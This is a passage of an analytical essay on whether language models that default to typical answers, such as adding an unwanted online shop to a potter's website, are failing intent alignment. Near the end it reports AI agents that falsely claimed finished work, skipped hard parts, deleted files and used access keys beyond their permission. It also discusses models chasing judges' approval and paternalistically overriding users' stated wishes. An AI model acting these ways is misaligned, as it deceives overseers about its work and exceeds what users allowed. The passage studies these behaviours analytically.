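| **Llama 3.1 8B, original** | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, quality only** | 2.08 | 48.7 |
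| **Llama 3.1 8B, Darling** | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, original** | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, quality only** | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, Darling** | 4.26 | 80.4 |

Training for quality alone made both models less varied. Darling avoided this loss and scored higher for quality, possibly because varied attempts help a model find better answers during training.

One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and a possible side effect. A user shopping for a leather wallet asked for one website and said they didn't need the whole thought process. The original 70B model suggested Amazon all four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but each time it added several lines of reasons the user had said they didn't need.

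*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) replaces the groups with a geometric measure. It represents each answer as a point in space and rewards sets of answers that span a large volume. The volume is zero if two answers are identical. The paper also reports much greater variety without a loss of quality.

### What people do with alternatives

Kim and colleagues trained models to decide when to offer options. Their simulated user starts with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and discovers narrower ones, such as a pet and then a cat. The user can't yet answer an open question like "what type of pet?" but can discover the wish for a cat if the model suggests one or makes several suggestions that come close. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to a point for excessive length.

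In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 per cent for discovering users' wishes, compared with 39.0 per cent for the same model with suitable instructions. CollabLLM, which learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, did no better than the model it was built on. This is partly because the simulation assumes that people can't answer open questions about wishes they haven't formed.

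A study with 75 people gave weaker support. Among those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the instructed one. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84 and 80 per cent is one person. Some participants felt the model had anticipated what they wanted, but others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised".

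Early examples can also narrow people's ideas, an effect design researchers call *fixation*. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, asked 60 people to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw an example with 14 distinctive features. One group worked without help, one could search Google Images, and one could use the image generator Midjourney. According to the study's statistical model, a typical sketch shared about 24 per cent of the example's features without help, 33 per cent with image search and 35 per cent with Midjourney.

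Midjourney returned four images for every prompt, but having several options didn't prevent fixation. Some participants stopped copying the original example and fixated on the AI's images instead. Image search had nearly as large an effect on fixation as Midjourney, so the problem may be looking at pictures in general more than using AI.

Rough or partial options may leave people freer to form their own ideas. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's writing moved most toward the AI's suggestion when they received a complete answer, and less when they received an outline. The potter might therefore learn more about what she wants from three quick sketches than from one polished website.

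Using two models may also help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) found that people who wrote essays with one model had more similar ideas than people who wrote alone, while those who used two different models did not. The two models also had complementary roles, so it is unclear whether the roles or the difference between the models kept the ideas varied.

An interface can also show the choices behind an answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built one for open-ended questions in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*. Someone who asks whether we should fear death first chooses whether to treat death as annihilation or as a transition to something else. Further choices lead to an answer, and the user can go back, change one and compare the results. For a studio website, one choice could be whether to sell online, which would show the user an assumption that isn't visible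 in the finished page.

The 15 participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind answers and explore alternatives. But they always used it after an ordinary tool, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the question. The system can also miss a choice, although it checks for missing options and experts helped adapt it to each field.

Comparing alternatives takes effort, but *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no statistically significant increase in mental workload when people saw many responses instead of one. The paper notes that participants may not have engaged fully with all the responses.

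### When the assistant remembers the user

A stored profile can spare people from repeating stable preferences. If an assistant has saved a note that the potter sells only in person, it can leave the shopping cart off her next web page without asking.

People don't always prefer answers that draw on their personal memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT requests, written with and without those memories. With the ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without it 41.9 per cent of the time. When the instruction encouraged using memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. The study may understate the benefits of memory because it left out requests that depended on earlier conversations, where memory should help most.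 With the ordinary instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model can remember a user's preference correctly and still be wrong to apply it to the current request. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models by giving them a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. When the user has enough credit only for coffee from an urn, Claude Opus 5 advises them to skip the urn coffee and visit another shop later.

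The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs, and gave two suitable answers in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent. These figures exclude answers that let the user choose whether to follow the preference, though some users might have found such answers helpful. The models did better when choosing from prepared replies, with both choices right in 23.6 to 66.4 per cent of pairs. They can therefore sometimes pick a suitable answer that they wouldn't write.

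In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that models that follow stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. One reason may be that any text in the prompt makes related words more likely. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a note that the user enjoys lively gatherings makes words such as "reunion" much more likely in an answer about a moody cat.

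Memory can therefore replace a default based on other people with one based on the user's past. If the potter helps a friend who does sell online, the assistant might wrongly leave out the shop. A mistaken memory could be worse. If the assistant saved her silence about the first cart as approval, it could repeat the same error in every later project.

### When answers shouldn't vary

Some requests need the same answer every time. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variety is useful for creative work and for representing different groups, but harmful when a question has a factual answer or safety depends on consistent behaviour. A single request can involve both. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain may benefit from seeing a range of treatments, but the facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses shouldn't change between answers. *Task-Dependent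 Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* makes a similar distinction for problem solving, where the method may vary but the final answer should not.

Even creative work has parts that most people want to be conventional. Kim and colleagues found that their trained models gained less in technical writing, partly because the models varied structural conventions that the articles needed to follow. The potter may want to compare five very different pages, but all five should give the same opening hours.

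## Is falling back on the typical answer a failure of intent alignment?

Whether falling back on the typical answer is a failure of alignment depends partly on whether "alignment" refers to what a system is trying to do or to what it achieves. A model that gives the potter a shop may have been trying to help her, even though it served her badly.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes the first view. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment", for example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but sometimes misunderstands an instruction, or doesn't know the employer's preferences well enough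 to see that a side effect is bad. Under this definition, learning more would make the assistant better at the job without making it more aligned.

In Christiano's example, an AI system goes to the store to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, "what the operator wants" refers to the thing itself, oranges, so the system isn't trying to do what the operator wants. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase is a description, so the system is trying to get whatever the operator wants and has a false belief about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the trip for apples as aligned. If the potter's model added the shop because it believed she wanted one, it made the same kind of mistake.

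Some wrong defaults can still count as alignment failures under this definition, though. Christiano says that an aligned system would also try to do what its operator wants when deciding whether to ask a question. It would consider how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge all of these and still be aligned. But it would be hard to describe a system that ignored them as trying to do what its operator wants.

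It is also hard to tell a mistaken belief from a different aim. Suppose an assistant puts a shop on every studio website. After one site, we might say it was wrong about what the customer wanted. If it continues after a hundred customers have complained, it is better described as trying to build shops. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and that "what the operator wants" is even more problematic.

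A further objection is that Christiano's definition makes helping people understand their own wishes a matter of competence, which may make it seem less important. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. Someone who thinks that misunderstanding people's wishes will do serious harm could accept the distinction and still disagree about the urgency.

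### Which of her wishes does the shop miss?

"What she wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or interests. He also discusses moral values, which matter less here. The table applies these distinctions to the potter.

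| What the system follows | What this means for the potter | Does a page with a shop miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | A website for her studio | No |
| **Intentions** | A website that brings people to the studio | Yes |
| **Revealed preferences** | Whatever her behaviour suggests she likes | It may seem not to, if she keeps the page |
| **Informed preferences** | What she would want if she thought clearly and knew the options | Probably, unless learning more would change her mind |
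| **Interests** | What would be good for her | Perhaps not, if she needs the income |

Someone who checks the page only against the user's instructions would pass it. A company that counts every page a user keeps as a success might pass it too, although she may have kept it because she couldn't say what was wrong.

The last row shows why it matters which of these a system is supposed to follow. An online shop might keep a struggling studio in business, which would serve her interests even though she didn't intend to have one. The default would then have helped her by chance, not because the model understood her better. If the model deliberately added a shop for her own good after she had said she didn't want one, most people would call that paternalism.

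### When the goal is still forming

Christiano's example assumes the operator already prefers oranges. Jo and colleagues argue that people often turn to an AI system before they have formed a goal, so a prompt may be only an early sign of what they will want. They call it a *Fantasia interaction* when the system commits to one concrete interpretation of such a prompt. The name comes from the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse, a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

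The comparison is imperfect, because the broom does only what Mickey told it to do, whereas the potter never mentioned a shop. But both the broom and the model carry on as if they had the complete request. Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that can follow:

- **Premature execution:** the system finishes the work before the user knows what she wants, and she has to inspect and repair it.
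- **False satisfaction:** the answer feels helpful at the time but doesn't serve her longer-term goals. Someone with burnout might ask for productivity tips, for example, and get tips that leave the burnout untouched.
- **Anchoring:** the first draft shapes her later thinking, so her revisions stay close to it.

They regard this as an alignment problem rather than a prompting problem because users who haven't formed a goal can't fix it just by writing more carefully. Instruction tuning teaches models to produce a good result in one reply, as if the user's intent were settled and complete. The product also encourages haste, because a single text box leads people to make a single request and another prompt feels free once they have paid for a subscription.

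Jo and colleagues also criticise research that treats users as "oracles" who know exactly what they want. They tested CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, which train models to ask questions, on realistic scenarios and concluded that such methods focus on finding out what the user meant. They want assistants to choose between four actions: suggesting other kinds of help, asking for missing information, helping the user form a goal, and producing the result. Helping the potter form a goal might mean asking what she hopes will happen after someone visits her page, before discussing its features.

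Their argument is persuasive about undecided people, but an assistant has to recognise them. Jo and colleagues admit that prompts are very weak evidence of a user's state of mind. A potter who has planned her site for months and one who thought of it a minute ago might send the same five words, and the first might resent a conversation about her hopes. The paper also relies on earlier research and selected examples, and doesn't measure how often Fantasia interactions occur or how much its remedies would help.

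Some of its examples also go beyond what the user intends. When a student asks an assistant to solve a problem set, Jo and colleagues think the assistant should help the student understand the missing concepts. This may well be in the student's interest, but the student might just want the answers. Askell and Carlsmith are more cautious in Anthropic's constitution. They note that a person who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that this changes if the person has said they want to improve or if the model can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest.

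Christiano could accept much of this and still call the model aligned, because treating a half-formed goal as complete might be another honest mistake. The disagreement is then partly about what current models are trying to do. If a model is trying to help the potter and wrongly assumes that she has told it enough, it has misjudged her. But if training has taught it to satisfy the prompt regardless of who sent it or what they wanted, it is misaligned even by Christiano's narrow definition.

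### Judging by results

Liu and colleagues propose the ideal of *outcome alignment*, which concerns what the system delivers. In their example of the retried payments, customers who pay twice have little reason to care whether the agent meant well.

The definition is strict. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on stand for the true requirements, each equal to 1 if the finished work meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is their product:

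*U* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

A single unmet requirement makes *U* zero. An agent is outcome-aligned if it delivers work with *U* = 1 even when the user has stated only some of the requirements. To do so, it has to treat the instruction as evidence about the outcome the user wants, not as the objective, and look for missing requirements before anyone complains.

This standard is closer to what people care about when they hire someone, and it doesn't require anyone to work out a machine's motives. But it combines alignment with ability. Gemma-4-31B, one of the weaker models Liu and colleagues tested, completed only 1.6 per cent of the tasks even when the instructions covered every requirement, and they attribute such scores to limited capability. A low score on partial instructions is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is trying to help. A default can also meet the standard by luck,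 if the user wants the usual thing.

The ideal also needs true requirements that exist before the work begins, as they did in the tasks Liu and colleagues built. If the potter's files contain a note saying that she sells only in person, "no shop" could be a true requirement, and an agent that ignored the note would fail. But she also wants a page that feels right, and if she can't settle what that means until she has seen some drafts, the agent has nothing to discover yet.

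### A machine that doesn't know its goal

*Assistance games* offer a mathematical account of how a system could try to do what someone wants without assuming that it already knows what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, written θ. The person knows θ. The machine has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates as it observes what the person does:

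P(θ | message) ∝ P(message | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the machine's estimate before it reads the message, and P(message | θ) is the chance that someone with those preferences would send it. Since the machine scores well only if the person gets what she wants, it has a reason to ask questions when the answers are worth the effort. It should also take her objections seriously, because they are evidence about its own goal.

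In such a game, what the user leaves out is also evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of all studio owners who ask for a website want a shop, that 30 per cent of those who want one mention it, and that 60 per cent of those who don't want one say so. Then 56 per cent of all the owners want a shop but don't mention it (0.8 × 0.7), and 8 per cent don't want one but don't say so (0.2 × 0.4). An assistant that receives a message like the potter's, which doesn't mention selling online, should therefore raise its estimate that she wants a shop from 80 to 87.5 per cent (56/64).

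This reasoning works only if the assistant is right about what people would mention. The potter may not realise that her way of selling is unusual. If only 10 per cent of owners like her would mention it, those who stay silent make up 18 per cent of the total (0.2 × 0.9), and the correct estimate is about 76 per cent (56/74). The assistant estimates its chance of being wrong at 12.5 per cent, but the chance is really 24 per cent. If its policy were to ask whenever the chance of error exceeded 20 per cent, it would fail to ask her.

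Jo and colleagues raise the deeper objection that users might not know their own reward function. The standard game assumes that the person knows θ and only the machine has to learn it. If the potter makes up an answer when the assistant asks about prices, the assistant will treat the answer as information about a settled preference and become more confident without good reason.

Her preferences may also change in response to what she sees. If a designer rewarded the system for her satisfaction at the end, it could score well either by learning what she wants or by getting her used to something easy to provide. Showing her a conventional page first might do the latter. The original game rules out such changes by keeping θ fixed.

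Researchers could change the game so that the potter and the assistant both learn about her preferences. The assistant would treat her early answers as weak evidence and use drafts to help them both learn more. This version would suit her better, but it needs a realistic model of how people form preferences. It also leaves open which preference should count if one sequence of drafts would lead her to love a plain page and another a colourful one.

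Assistance games are therefore more useful as an ideal than as a description of current chatbots. An assistant that met this ideal might still give the potter a shop, but only as a best guess that it was ready to revise.

### An honest guess or a wish to please?

This suggests a middle position, in which a wrong default is not a failure of intent alignment if the system keeps track of how unsure it is and acts accordingly, but may be one if training has rewarded pleasing, conventional answers regardless of what the user wants. Both kinds of system could build the same page from the potter's five words, so we can't tell from the page alone which one she is dealing with.

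The training method also can't settle by itself whether typical answers are a failure of intent alignment. Judges tend to prefer more predictable text, which is some reason to suspect that the model is aiming for their approval. But Christiano warns against assuming that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Rewarding familiar pages could teach a model to aim for the judges' approval, or it could produce a model that is trying to help but is mistaken about what most people want.

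To tell these apart, researchers could change one part of the situation at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

| Change | If the system tracks its uncertainty | If it produces what judges like |
|---|---|---|
| **Make a wrong guess more harmful to the user** | It asks or warns her more often | It carries on, unless judges reward caution |
| **Add evidence about her that judges won't see** | It changes the page | It keeps the conventional page |
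| **Change the judges' taste but not her wishes** | It keeps the page that suits her | It changes the page to suit the judges |
| **Ask what it assumed** | It names the guesses most likely to matter | It presents the page as simply what she requested |

The third test is the most informative because a model may also add a shop out of habit, without estimating what the potter wants or what judges would like. Such a model could fail the first two tests, but a change in the judges' taste wouldn't affect it. Calling it misaligned would stretch the idea of "trying", though it would be too generous to call its default an honest guess.

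In the maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, agents acted on shared systems about as readily as on contained ones, which is evidence against the idea that those models considered how much harm a mistake could do. But all ten models in the CORE-100 experiment nearly always changed their answers when the prompt stated the missing fact. We would expect this from a model trying to help, but also from one trying to please a judge who had read the same prompt.

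*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives more direct evidence of approval-seeking. When he gave models long and difficult tasks, they often skipped the harder parts, claimed to have finished and wrote reports that made the work look complete. When he asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He thinks this pattern comes from training that rewards models for appearing to succeed on work that is hard to check, but suspects it reflects a mixture of learned habits more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

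This account is limited evidence about the potter's case. It relies mostly on one person's experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, for unusually demanding tasks. The researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The models also left out things he had explicitly requested, whereas the potter never said how she sells. Still, it is hard to check whether a website suits someone who hasn't stated her tastes, so the same incentives could apply.

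The distinction affects what would help her. If the page is the model's best guess at what she wants, she can improve it by telling the model more about herself, and developers can help by training the model to ask better questions. If the model is optimizing for her approval, more information might only help it produce a page that impresses her at first sight. Developers would then need to change what training rewards, for instance by asking her months later whether the site brought in visitors.

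### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to look beyond the literal request. Claude's constitution describes helpfulness as more than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Under the constitution, Claude would be reading a request too liberally if it substantially changed an essay's content when the user wanted to improve its flow. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. For example, if it notices other bugs while fixing the one the user mentioned, it should point them out but need not fix them.

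The model is supposed to find the most plausible interpretation without making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. It should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity", but the constitution also lists asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the behaviours that make Claude annoying. This guidance doesn't settle the potter's case. If most studio owners want a shop, a page with a shop may well be the most plausible interpretation of her message. Whether the message is genuinely ambiguous depends on how likely and how serious a mistake has to be before the model should ask, which the constitution leaves to the model's judgment.

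OpenAI and Christiano differ on what counts as misalignment. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a category of risk called "misaligned goals", which includes cases where the assistant pursues the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task. Christiano would call many of these cases honest mistakes. Under the Spec, the assistant should reduce this risk by considering which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking questions where appropriate. This is more useful in the potter's case than a general rule about ambiguity, because adding a checkout clearly depends on the assumption that she sells online.

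OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concern teenagers, false premises, older models and honesty about what the assistant can do. None of the listed changes is about how models should interpret incomplete requests.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. They are still useful for judging a default. The potter disliked her page, but the model would have followed much of this guidance if it had considered the alternatives and chosen the most likely one. It would have fallen short if it had never considered how she sells, even if the page happened to suit her.

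### In defence of the default

There is a good case for letting models fall back on typical answers. Defaults save people from specifying hundreds of details they don't care about. They also make a system predictable. Someone who knows that an assistant usually includes a shop can say "no shop", and will know what to expect next time. OpenAI's first Model Spec included defaults alongside objectives and rules as its three kinds of principle, in a framework meant to let users and developers adjust a model's behaviour within clear boundaries. An assistant that tried to guess each person's private wishes would be harder to adjust, because the same words could produce a different page for every user and nobody would know which clue had caused the difference.

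Those guesses could also be intrusive or wrong. Suppose the assistant notices in the potter's files that few people visit on weekdays. It might decide that she really wants more income and add a shop, even after she has written "no online sales". If she complains, it can reply that it was serving her deeper goal. This is the main danger in treating instructions as mere evidence of what a user wants. A plain instruction protects her because she can point to what she wrote. Liu and colleagues limit the danger by considering only requirements that the project can confirm. Askell and Carlsmith also set a limit in the constitution. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way.

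The danger grows when a system can act on its guesses about what a user wants. The Redwood Research account mentions agents that, to complete difficult tasks, deleted files or used access keys they shouldn't have. Those agents were pursuing success at the task, not a user's hidden wishes, but an agent allowed to act on its guesses about those wishes would have even more excuses for exceeding its instructions.

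This defence works best for people who know what the defaults are. The potter can't rule out a shop in advance if she doesn't expect one, and if she doesn't want it, including it is a mistake even if it was predictable. The defence is also a stronger argument for making conventional choices than for making them without telling her. The assistant could build the usual page and add one sentence: "I've included an online shop, which I can remove if you sell only in person." The note would take her a few seconds to read and would alert her to the shop if she didn't want it. No reply could list every default, so the assistant would have to judge which ones matter most to her, and it could mention only those it recognised as assumptions.
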